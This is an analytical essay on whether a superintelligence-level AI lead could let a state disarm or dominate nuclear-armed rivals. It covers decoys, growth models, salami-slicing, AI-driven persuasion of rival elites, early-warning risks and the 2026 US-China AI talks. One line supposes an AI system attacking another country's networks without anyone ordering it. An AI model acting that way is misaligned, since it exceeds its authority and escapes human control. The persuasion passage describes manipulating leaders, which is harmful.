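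The defender also knows its own weapons better than the attacker does, as Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of a book on AI and nuclear war. The defender can simulate an attack on them and try out different countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet. Lin gives past examples of countermeasures: states responded to missile defences by putting several warheads and decoys on each missile, and when radar exposed bombers, air forces learned to jam it and to fly low.

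Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also describes how a launcher that has been located may move before the information reaches a weapon and the weapon reaches the launcher. AI could shorten the time needed to pass on the information more easily than the weapon's travel time. Horowitz writes about AI built for particular tasks and sets AGI aside, so his article is better evidence about the next generation of military systems than about superintelligence.

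This asymmetry is the sceptics' best argument, but it combines the protection of hiding weapons with that of creating doubt. If weapons are hidden well, some will survive whatever the attacker believes, while doubt deters only an attacker who feels it. Horowitz warns that people often trust a new technology too much in its early years, before they have learned where it fails. A government that wrongly believed its AI had seen through every decoy would not be deterred by the decoys. Its strike would fail and provoke retaliation, so it would have started a war without gaining a monopoly.

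### Deception and the limits of computation

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), the book that Lin reviews, RAND researcher Edward Geist gives two independent reasons why better sensors and computers would not reveal the position of every enemy weapon. American commanders have expected this kind of total awareness for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That quarter-century is over, and mobile missiles are still hard to find.

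Geist's first reason is that information can be false. Sensors malfunction, and enemies plant misleading evidence. Lin explains that analysts need a theory about which data to ignore, and that collecting more data of the same doubtful quality doesn't give them one. AI could worsen this problem by making deception easier. Karadeniz's (2025) review describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception.

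Hendrycks and colleagues list almost the same device as a superweapon, but one that a leading state would use against its rivals. Either side could use it, but it would help the defender more. An attacker could hide its preparations or slow the response, but a disarming strike would still depend on finding the launchers. A defender could use deception to keep the attacker from finding them.

This argument partly holds against a superintelligent opponent. If a real launcher and a decoy produce identical sensor readings, no amount of intelligence can distinguish them using those readings alone. But a superintelligence could look for differences in other kinds of sensor data, in intercepted messages or in the crews' habits. The decoys would have to match real launchers in every way the attacker can observe, and a country far behind in AI may not know what the attacker can observe. Lin reports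 that Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side developing countermeasures, which assumes that this side has good AI too. A country without it would do better to rely on simple concealment, such as tunnels, than on elaborate illusions.

The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same sensor readings. More data rule out some arrangements, but the new data must also be reconciled with everything collected before. Geist argues that the computing power needed for a complete picture of those forces grows faster than anyone could supply it.

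A simplified tracking problem gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that a satellite photographs 100 identical trucks, and photographs them again after they have moved. The number of ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second is

100! = 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 ≈ 10¹⁵⁸.

With two pictures, standard algorithms can find the best match quickly. If the best match depends on comparing three or more pictures jointly, the general problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most experts believe none exists. If they are right, a superintelligence could not find one either.

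Lin identifies two ways around this obstacle. The result applies to the worst case, and real cases may be much easier. Trucks on separate roads fifty miles apart are easy to match, and so are trucks photographed every few seconds, because each has barely moved. An attacker could also accept an approximate solution, which often takes far less computing.

Both of these have drawbacks for the attacker. Its opponent can deliberately create hard cases, for instance by mixing launchers with decoys. And a solution that is right about 99 trucks out of 100 still leaves a nuclear missile unaccounted for. However, an attacker using nuclear weapons doesn't need exact positions. In the unclassified models that Winter-Levy describes, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so its computer only has to keep that area small enough to bombard.

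Complexity theory therefore does not show that a superintelligence couldn't find a few hundred vehicles. Fearon says the problem may be intractable, but Winter-Levy, who agrees with Geist that deterrence will probably survive, isn't sure he would go that far. The argument from deception is stronger because the defender can remove the information instead of hoping its opponent can't process it.

### What the sceptics concede

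Most of these arguments assume that a threatened state has time to respond. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt their arsenals. If it does, those rivals will be vulnerable for a time. Governments do not always adapt promptly. He cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them between the 1960s and the 1980s. That helped the United States trail them, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

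The danger would be greatest in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus". She and Winter-Levy still expect physical limits and slow-moving military institutions to hinder the leader, but they want governments to prepare for the possibility.

Winter-Levy also points out that some breakthroughs would be hard for rivals to detect. They would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield, but they might not notice that it had suddenly become much better at analysing data it already collected. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on countermeasures, since a government may not start work on them until it knows it is in danger. To be safe, it would have to start when a breakthrough was only possible.

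Acting early carries its own risks. Building more warheads and decoys is expensive and increases mistrust. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and letting junior commanders order a launch makes a deterrent harder to disable but easier to use by mistake. Fearon expects this kind of arms race if AGI weakens existing forces. He thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

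The danger may depend on how secure each state felt to begin with. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second strike have little reason to take risks such as automating their early-warning systems, while those that fear losing it have much more reason to do so. On that reasoning, the same advance in AI would put less pressure on the United States, with its large submarine force, than on North Korea, whose small arsenal is mostly on land.

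## The case that a state could dominate without disarming its rivals

Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy treat the question as mostly settled if a rival's weapons survive. Some writers on superintelligence accept that the weapons will probably survive but doubt that they will protect their owners. A state can credibly threaten nuclear use over only a few things, above all invasion and the survival of its government. A state with an enormous AI lead might achieve subnuclear dominance by taking almost everything else, including markets, allies and disputed territory, until its rivals still had all their warheads but very little influence.

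The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state could dominate its rivals without disarming them. According to the essay, a state would probably never be certain enough that a disarming strike would work to risk one. It instead proposes "escalation management", in which the leader weakens a rival in steps too small to justify nuclear war and uses persuasion to influence how the rival's government reacts. Both methods depend on the leader having far greater resources, so the argument starts with economic growth.

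### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose that two economies start out equal, and that one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent. After *t* years the ratio between them is

(1.30 / 1.03)ᵗ.

This is about 10 to 1 after ten years, 105 to 1 after twenty and 1,080 to 1 after thirty.

No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent a year. AI might change this by letting an economy manufacture workers, which it can't do now. If AI and robots could do every job, a country could spend its output on building more of them, and they would produce more output to spend. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The industrial explosion* estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold even before robots replace human workers,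 because AI would direct those workers, run organisations better and push more people into manual jobs. But the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible and provide very little information about how likely it is.

Fast growth does not make one country dominant if every country shares in it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at when a leader would pull away. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it calls this work speculative, noting that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. In its simplest model, a country's output follows

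Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster and their growth keeps accelerating. The table applies the formula to two economies, one of which starts at twice the size of the other.

| Growth of the larger economy so far | Growth of the smaller economy so far | Ratio between them |
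|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 to 1 |
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 3 to 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 11 to 1 |
| 100-fold | just under 2-fold | 101 to 1 |

When the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has not quite doubled. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it predicts infinite output at a finite date, but it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming without either side attacking the other.

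The model assumes that countries don't trade with each other, and trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. Forethought thinks an AI lead could give the United States that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, so the factor presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

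Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to make each discovery from scratch, while other countries can steal it, buy it or reverse-engineer it. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by instructing German workers in German factories, but the new robots they built would be in Germany. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to forbid many such sales and accept slower growth at first. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen if America and its allies extended their controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. It also considers a coup by a small group that wanted power for its own sake.

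A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do the research, no human will know the important secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a severe trade embargo. It is very uncertain whether nuclear powers would hold back in this way. Forethought's analysis also leaves out military intervention.

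Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, builds a fuller model with two blocs. It follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it. A lead normally fades as the follower copies and invests. But it can also feed itself, because using AI more widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens when

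βρ > λₓλ_z,

where β is the rate at which wider use improves the technology, ρ is the rate at which better technology widens use, and λₓ and λ_z describe how fast leads in quality and use fade. If both leads faded at a rate of 0.2 a year, β and ρ would only have to exceed 0.2 each.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. Depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded, 39 to 62 per cent of the runs reached an income gap of 100 to 1 within twenty years, which requires a difference in growth rates of about 26 percentage points. In 20 to 24 per cent, incomes were moving back towards parity. In the rest, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average after twenty years.

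These percentages are not real-world probabilities. In 96 per cent of the runs that reached 100 to 1, better AI directly sped up the development of still better AI. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of all runs. A narrower range would have produced far fewer extreme gaps. When the follower's side waited until the gap was 5 to 1 to impose strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, it prevented a gap of 100 to 1 in only about 12 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing AI progress, compared with 93 per cent of the others. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would also probably struggle to impose such restrictions.

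The country with the best AI may not be the one that grows fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* says labour markets, public finances and social readiness will matter as much as building the leading models. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states could be the first to industrialise with AGI even if others develop it first.

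### What wealth can buy from a nuclear state

The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, as Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview. Yet they still cannot make North Korea give way on the things it cares about most. In the example above, a state growing at 30 per cent a year would need thirty years to open a gap that size over a rival growing at 3 per cent. Winter-Levy allows that AI might produce new kinds of power that get around nuclear weapons. But he describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed, and says even that is generous.

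The comparison has the same flaw as Fearon's use of North Korea, since Chinese support and the artillery within range of Seoul also protect the country. It also shows that wealth cannot easily buy obedience on matters of survival. North Korea has kept its government and its weapons but has very little say in how the rest of the world runs. If Russia or China were in that position, it would have lost most of what makes it a great power, though no foreign state would govern it.

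The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. The nineteenth-century divergence led to political control, as when Britain forced China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. But Britain had warships that China could not resist, and China had no way to threaten London. A state with a nuclear arsenal could still threaten a richer rival, however large the economic gap between them became.

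*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the Soviet Union as a better historical example. The United States never defeated it militarily, but an expensive arms race against a richer opponent contributed to its collapse, even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. However, Russia inherited the arsenal, so the collapse removed a rival for a time but did not give the United States control over Russia.

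Enough wealth could also let the leader disarm its rival after all. Suppose the rival spends 2 per cent of its output on missiles, and the leader must spend ten dollars to neutralise each dollar's worth. If the two economies are the same size, the leader has to spend 20 per cent of its output, which is close to a war economy. If the leader's economy is ten times as large, it has to spend 2 per cent, and if it is a hundred times as large, 0.2 per cent. A cost-exchange ratio that favours the rival therefore protects it only while its economy keeps up with the leader's. The leader still couldn't be certain of finding every hidden weapon, but it could pay for many attempts.

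### Demands too small to fight over

A state that leads in AI could use its strength to make a series of demands, none of which is worth a nuclear war to its rivals. Strategists call this salami-slicing. The essay's example is Taiwan. The United States could build up overwhelming conventional strength in the region while using propaganda to encourage China's elite to believe that a war over Taiwan would end in humiliation. It could also use AI to carry out a stream of deniable attacks on China's industry and military research. Each success would widen the gap and make the next demand harder to resist.

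But nobody knows which slice will make a rival escalate. According to the essay, a leader's decision to escalate depends on how secure the government feels, on domestic politics and even on personal honour. A leader might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor. Rivals also have good reason to be vague about their limits, since stating them clearly would show the other side how far it can safely go. And a leader may not know what they would do until the moment comes, in which case there is no secret plan for a spy or an AI system to discover.

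Suppose that each demand carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, independently of the others. The risk from twenty demands is then

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

and from fifty it is 0.64. A demand can be fairly safe when it is part of a policy that isn't.

It may be more realistic to assume that the rival has a fixed limit that the leader cannot see. If this limit is equally likely to be at any of ten successive demands, the first demand carries a 10 per cent risk of reaching it. If the rival has given way five times, the sixth demand carries a 20 per cent risk, and if it has given way eight times, the ninth carries a 50 per cent risk. The leader would grow more confident with each success while the danger increased.

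What a government will tolerate can also change, which is the best argument for going slowly. A government that has accepted one loss may get used to it, and may be too weak to contest the next. But it may also decide that the demands will never end and make a stand over something small. The United States, for example, threatened nuclear war over West Berlin, which was only half a city. West Berlin lay about 100 miles inside Soviet-controlled territory, surrounded by much stronger conventional forces, and presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both knew that they could not defend it against a determined attack. A contributor to *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of the nuclear revolution, argues that only the threat of nuclear war made its defence possible.

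A careful leader would therefore stop well short of where it thought the limit was. It might win disputed islands, trade concessions or the loyalty of a rival's allies this way. The rival's own territory and government would come last, since the limit is most likely to be there.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force with conventional weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear ones. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, some as far away as the Amur region on the Chinese border, and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine said it had destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, including some used for nuclear command and control. Kristensen and Korda's estimates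 imply that Russia lost about seven bombers.

Moscow had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could lead to a nuclear response. The attack showed that a government's declared threshold does not reliably predict what it will do. This helps the case for small demands, because it suggests that a nuclear state will absorb losses its doctrine calls intolerable.

But it is weak evidence that a leading AI power could do the same repeatedly. Russia still had its missiles and submarines, so the attack never threatened its ability to retaliate. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and was already at war, defending itself against a Russian invasion. Moscow might have reacted very differently to the same attack from the United States, which could have followed it with a nuclear strike. It is also hard to estimate the risk of a nuclear response from one case. Even if the chance had been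 one in three, the most likely outcome would still have been no nuclear response.

The attack is also an awkward precedent for domination by the strong, because the weaker side carried it out. One analyst compared a drone costing $500 with a bomber worth tens of millions. The attack required neither superintelligence nor a large economy. A country that had fallen far behind could use similar methods against a leader's power stations and data centres, and would have less of its own to lose.

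### Persuading the people who decide

A state could make small demands of a rival much more safely if AI could predict or change what the rival's leaders would do. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI that surpasses humans in general must also surpass them at persuasion, and that it could run enormous campaigns tailored to each person. Its evidence is that the algorithms that choose what people see online already shape their preferences without their noticing.

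This doesn't show how much even a perfect persuader could achieve. An AI system could be better than every human at changing minds and still fail to talk a president into surrendering a province. Social media algorithms mostly influence low-stakes choices, whereas a leader deciding whether to give in to a nuclear rival has advisers, enemies at home and good reason to be suspicious. The essay itself leaves open whether persuasion would work on the most important decisions.

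It expects a leader with no AI assistance to be very vulnerable, and one with trustworthy AI advisers to be fairly safe. The leader would trust these advisers, who would also have the advantage of arguing for the truth. They would lose that second advantage if the rival's claims were true. In the Taiwan example, the propaganda is that China would lose a conventional war. If the United States really had built up overwhelming strength, an honest Chinese AI adviser would agree. The leader would then be yielding to military power rather than deception, and could still respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

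Manipulation meant to make a rival more predictable could also backfire and make its leaders more erratic. A government that suspected its information was false might stop believing even genuine reassurances, and in a crisis those reassurances might be what kept it from escalating.

### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

According to the essay, a country's ability to resist would depend mainly on whether it had advanced AI of its own. The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, although China has fewer warheads than Russia and less developed forces. China could use its own AI to protect its leaders from manipulation, automate its industry and develop new weapons. As long as the United States was unsure that a first strike would work, China would have time to strengthen its forces, which would prolong that uncertainty.

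Russia has a much larger arsenal but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. In its scenario, the United States and China cover their interiors with factories that build more factories, while Russia's oil and the rest of its economy lose their importance. Nuclear weapons would then be Russia's only source of influence, and they are a poor tool for everyday bargaining because a state can hardly use them on a small scale. Russia would eventually become vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was, unless a country such as China supplied it with computing power and advanced models. China might well do so, since it would gain little from facing the United States alone.

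The essay regards the remaining nuclear states as much easier to dominate. They have fewer warheads, which makes a disarming strike or a missile defence more practical, and most depend more on trade. But the group includes Britain and France, American allies that would probably belong to any American-led bloc that outgrew the rest of the world. An attacker would also face a different problem with Britain's submarine on patrol than with Pakistan's stored weapons.

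The essay's example of leverage over a small nuclear state is China's control of North Korea's coal and food imports. That control may give China real influence, but North Korea has continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions that China repeatedly voted for.

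## The case that seeking dominance is dangerous whether or not it succeeds

A state that tried to dominate its rivals, by disarming or outgrowing them, would probably give them years to react. Their reaction would depend on what they believed about their own deterrents, and those beliefs could easily be wrong. Several scholars argue that war becomes more likely if governments expect one state to achieve nuclear primacy, even if primacy turns out to be impossible.

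### How a mistaken belief could lead to war

Horowitz describes strategic stability as a situation in which no state feels pressure to start or escalate a war. War can still happen, but only if a government deliberately chooses it. Secure second-strike forces help create this stability because a state that can retaliate later doesn't have to fire early. A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack can protect them in several ways, but each adds a danger and may look hostile to other states.

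| Response | How it protects retaliation | Danger it adds | How a rival might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads | More survive the same attack | A more destructive war if deterrence fails | A force large enough to strike first |
| Disperse trucks, submarines and bombers | The attacker has more places to search | More accidents with weapons in transit | Preparation for an attack |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | Retaliation against a false alarm | Missiles that could arrive with little notice |
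| Let junior commanders fire | Retaliation no longer depends on the capital | Unauthorised or mistaken use | A government losing control of its weapons |

China's nuclear build-up can look defensive to Beijing and offensive to Washington. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes China as on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. At the rates of destruction, disruption and interception in the earlier example, about 38 warheads would get through instead of 15, which Beijing could reasonably regard as modest insurance. But the United States has 400 silo-based missiles, so China would go from 1.5 warheads per American silo to almost four, enough to threaten every silo if the warheads were accurate and could all reach America. American submarines would still survive, but American planners would have a new argument for building more weapons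 or launching theirs sooner.

Jervis called this problem the security dilemma. What one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, even if neither wants a war.

Launching on warning is dangerous because a government has to judge an alarm within minutes. Horowitz gives the best-known case, from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. A more frightened officer might have judged the same alarm differently. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is *a*, the chance that an alarm is real is

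0.99a / (0.99a + 0.0001(1 − a)).

An alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real if *a* is one in a million, and about a 91 per cent chance if *a* is one in a thousand. A government that wrongly believed its rival was ready to disarm it could therefore be about 91 per cent sure that an alarm was real when such alarms were false 99 times out of 100, even though its sensors had not changed.

AI could weaken the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. If one AI system interpreted the data from both, a single flaw might produce two false alarms at once. Developers would also have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, and Horowitz thinks this makes hidden errors more likely.

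In a crisis, each government may also consider attacking because it expects to be attacked. Suppose that it expects to lose *F* if it strikes first and *S* if its rival does, that it loses nothing if neither strikes, and that it puts the chance of a rival attack at *q*. Striking first then appears to cost less than waiting when

q > F / S.

Under mutual assured destruction, a government would lose almost as much by striking first as by being struck first, so it would have to be nearly certain that an attack was coming before a first strike would reduce its expected losses. If it believes that new weapons would let it halve its losses by striking first, an attack need only be more than 50 per cent likely. If it believes they would cut its losses by nine-tenths, the threshold is 10 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation and should become more worried about being attacked, which gives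 it more reason to strike first as well.

Real governments don't decide on nuclear war with one inequality, and many leaders would refuse to strike first whatever the numbers were. But the calculation shows that the pressure to strike first comes from beliefs about *F*, which no government can test before a war, and that the prospect of limiting damage is enough to create it, even if neither side thinks it can escape retaliation altogether.

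### What experts told RAND in 2017

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018), written before Geist's book on deception, contains an early version of this argument. RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The first had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, who worked through scenarios such as the collapse of New START and China reaching nuclear parity with the United States and Russia. The second brought 19 people to San Francisco, including AI researchers from companies and universities and weapons experts from the national laboratories. The third had 15 participants, some from the Pentagon and the State Department, who discussed what governments could do.

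The participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken nuclear stability, but not on how or why. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed because it thought states would be able to fool any tracking system that relied on machine learning. That group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one AI system learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect.

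Geist and Lohn concluded that AI's effect depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can really do. They thought there were good technical reasons to expect AI to struggle with the tracking problem, but a rival's belief that a tracking system works is enough to be destabilising. They also suggested that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already worked. One reason to think so is that the rival can still use its weapons but expects to lose them soon, while the state building the system can't yet protect itself.

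The workshops are evidence of what about 50 well-informed people thought in 2017. They don't measure how governments behave. Geist and Lohn also set superintelligence aside because they thought it would either save or destroy humanity, which would limit its relevance to nuclear warfare. Their finding therefore applies most directly to AI that is powerful but still makes mistakes.

Their main real-world example is Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, which Russian television revealed in 2015 when it showed a briefing slide, supposedly by accident. They attribute the torpedo's development to Russia's fear of American counterforce weapons as well as missile defences.

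Beliefs of the kind they describe are now easy to find. Bracken, a retired Yale professor, writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, already provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He illustrates this with the phone app that car insurers use to monitor how their customers drive. But drivers install the app in return for a discount, while missile crews have every reason not to cooperate. Even so, a military planner who read Bracken's claim might hesitate to assume it was wrong.

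### Confidence and the careful use of AI

Horowitz argues that states take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If he is right, a state leading in AI that made its rivals doubt this ability would also make their nuclear forces more prone to error, and it would be one of the most likely victims of those errors.

The pressure can come from conventional war too. If AI made combat much faster, a government might fear losing a battle before it could decide anything, and adopt launch on warning or delegate authority in advance. Subnuclear dominance could therefore create some of the same dangers as an attempt at nuclear primacy, even if the leader never threatened its rivals' nuclear weapons.

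Horowitz also takes the opposite case seriously. Armed forces want weapons that work and test them strictly. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, so they have good reason not to hand it to a machine. A reliable algorithm might even make war less likely by detecting launches sooner and giving leaders more time to think. Uncrewed submarines that stayed at sea for months could make a small nuclear force more secure, though most countries would worry about losing control of them.

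He acknowledges that states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear forces, so nobody can yet test these claims properly. Russia shows how hard a test would be. It has the world's largest arsenal but has pursued Poseidon anyway, which seems to contradict the claim that low confidence leads to risky choices, unless Russia lacks confidence despite its arsenal. But if we infer that lack of confidence from the weapons Russia builds, we can't also use those weapons as evidence for the claim.

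Much of the danger does not depend on superintelligence or primacy. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add AI tools to their conventional and nuclear command systems. He worries that commanders short of time will choose from a list of options written by an algorithm, and that the list will leave out unusual solutions a person might have found. Under stress they may also trust the machine over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. The article is a short editorial by an advocate of arms control and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. But the tools it describes exist now, so these risks could arise well before any state had a serious chance of disarming a rival.

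### Automated threats in a survey experiment

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to coerce others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. The threat might become more believable if a computer would carry it out whatever the leader later wanted.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British MPs and members of the public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. The experiment varied how Russia would carry out the threat. When the threat was automated, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

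Including members of parliament makes the result more useful than a survey of the public alone, since some of them could one day take part in such a decision. But they were responding to an imaginary crisis, and their choices had no real consequences. The respondents were also British and considering a Russian threat, so Estonians or Chinese officials might react differently.

A more basic problem is that Russia would have to convince its opponents that the automated system existed and that no one in Moscow could switch it off. They would know that Russia had every reason to claim this while keeping a secret override. The experiment also tests only how the target of such a threat responds. If leaders want to keep control, as Horowitz himself argues, few would probably build such a system, although the Soviet Union did develop a partly automatic one for retaliation.

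The finding matters for the strategy of making demands too small to fight over, which depends on a weaker nuclear state being unwilling to escalate over each small loss. If that state had run out of other ways to resist, it might be tempted to set a limit beyond which it would escalate automatically. This could stop the leading state, but if the leading state misunderstood the limit or didn't believe in it, its next small demand might start a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

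### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps starts from the same concern about perceptions but concludes that shortening the period before AGI might make the world safer, provided that governments can observe one another's progress. In her chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that this period is the most dangerous time because states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She assumes it could last 15 to 30 years.

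Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities or limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI is even harder to observe than nuclear weapons were, because there are no missiles to count. Progress takes place in data, private code and computer clusters, and much of it comes from companies with their own aims.

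Kreps also expects AGI to help. She imagines governments and companies using it to forecast how a blockade or sanctions would affect a crisis. If rivals ran their own simulations on shared assumptions, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. This would require some openness, such as published test results and information about how much computing power and energy each developer used. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing this information while its rival hid it.

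This argument depends mainly on openness, which speed does not produce. The collection's editors point out that competitive pressure might make governments more secretive, including after AGI arrives. In another chapter, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that companies in a race already cut corners on safety and security. He also predicts that AI will be able to do almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and there is little reason to shorten it further.

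Clarity would calm governments only if it showed them that they were safe. If the sceptics are right that no AI system could find every hidden weapon, learning this sooner would end much needless fear, and Kreps has a good case. But if a rival learned from accurate information that the leader was a year away from finding all of the rival's mobile launchers, it would know how long it had to act. Brundage warns that a state in this position might feel compelled to strike first. It might also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Faster progress would leave it less time to find a peaceful alternative, such as moving more weapons to sea.

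Uncertainty can also protect the weaker side. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument relies on the attacker's doubts about whether it has found every weapon. An AI system that gave leaders better forecasts might reduce accidental wars but also remove the doubt that discourages deliberate ones.

### Arms control and the talks of 2026

Formal limits on nuclear weapons have weakened as these concerns have grown. Since New START expired in February 2026, Trump has called for a new and modernised agreement that includes China. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* explains that Beijing has little incentive to join because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The three leaders signed the declaration in Shenzhen in November, promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no date for it, according to The Korea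 Times.

Governments have made more progress on who decides to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Horowitz sees the agreement as a sign that rivals can cooperate to avoid a war neither wants. He lists the United States, China, Britain and France, but not Russia, as having said that they will not give AI a role in key decisions about nuclear weapons.

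In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House said the talks would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Such a channel could help if, for example, one country's AI system attacked the other's networks without anyone ordering it to.

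Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the new dialogue has also held its own formal session. After the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Efosa Udinmwen points out in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

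Even a detailed agreement of this kind would address only part of the problem. A rule that humans must make the decision helps to prevent accidental launches, but a president who ordered a disarming strike on an AI system's advice would still be following it. Nor would the rule stop either country from developing better ways to find the other's submarines. As Kimball argues, there is also no agreed definition of human control and no way to check that anyone is exercising it. He wants nuclear states to build automatic barriers into their command systems to block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear use, and to move away from plans for immediate retaliation. Moving away from those plans would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, but a government would probably agree to it only if it trusted its forces to survive.

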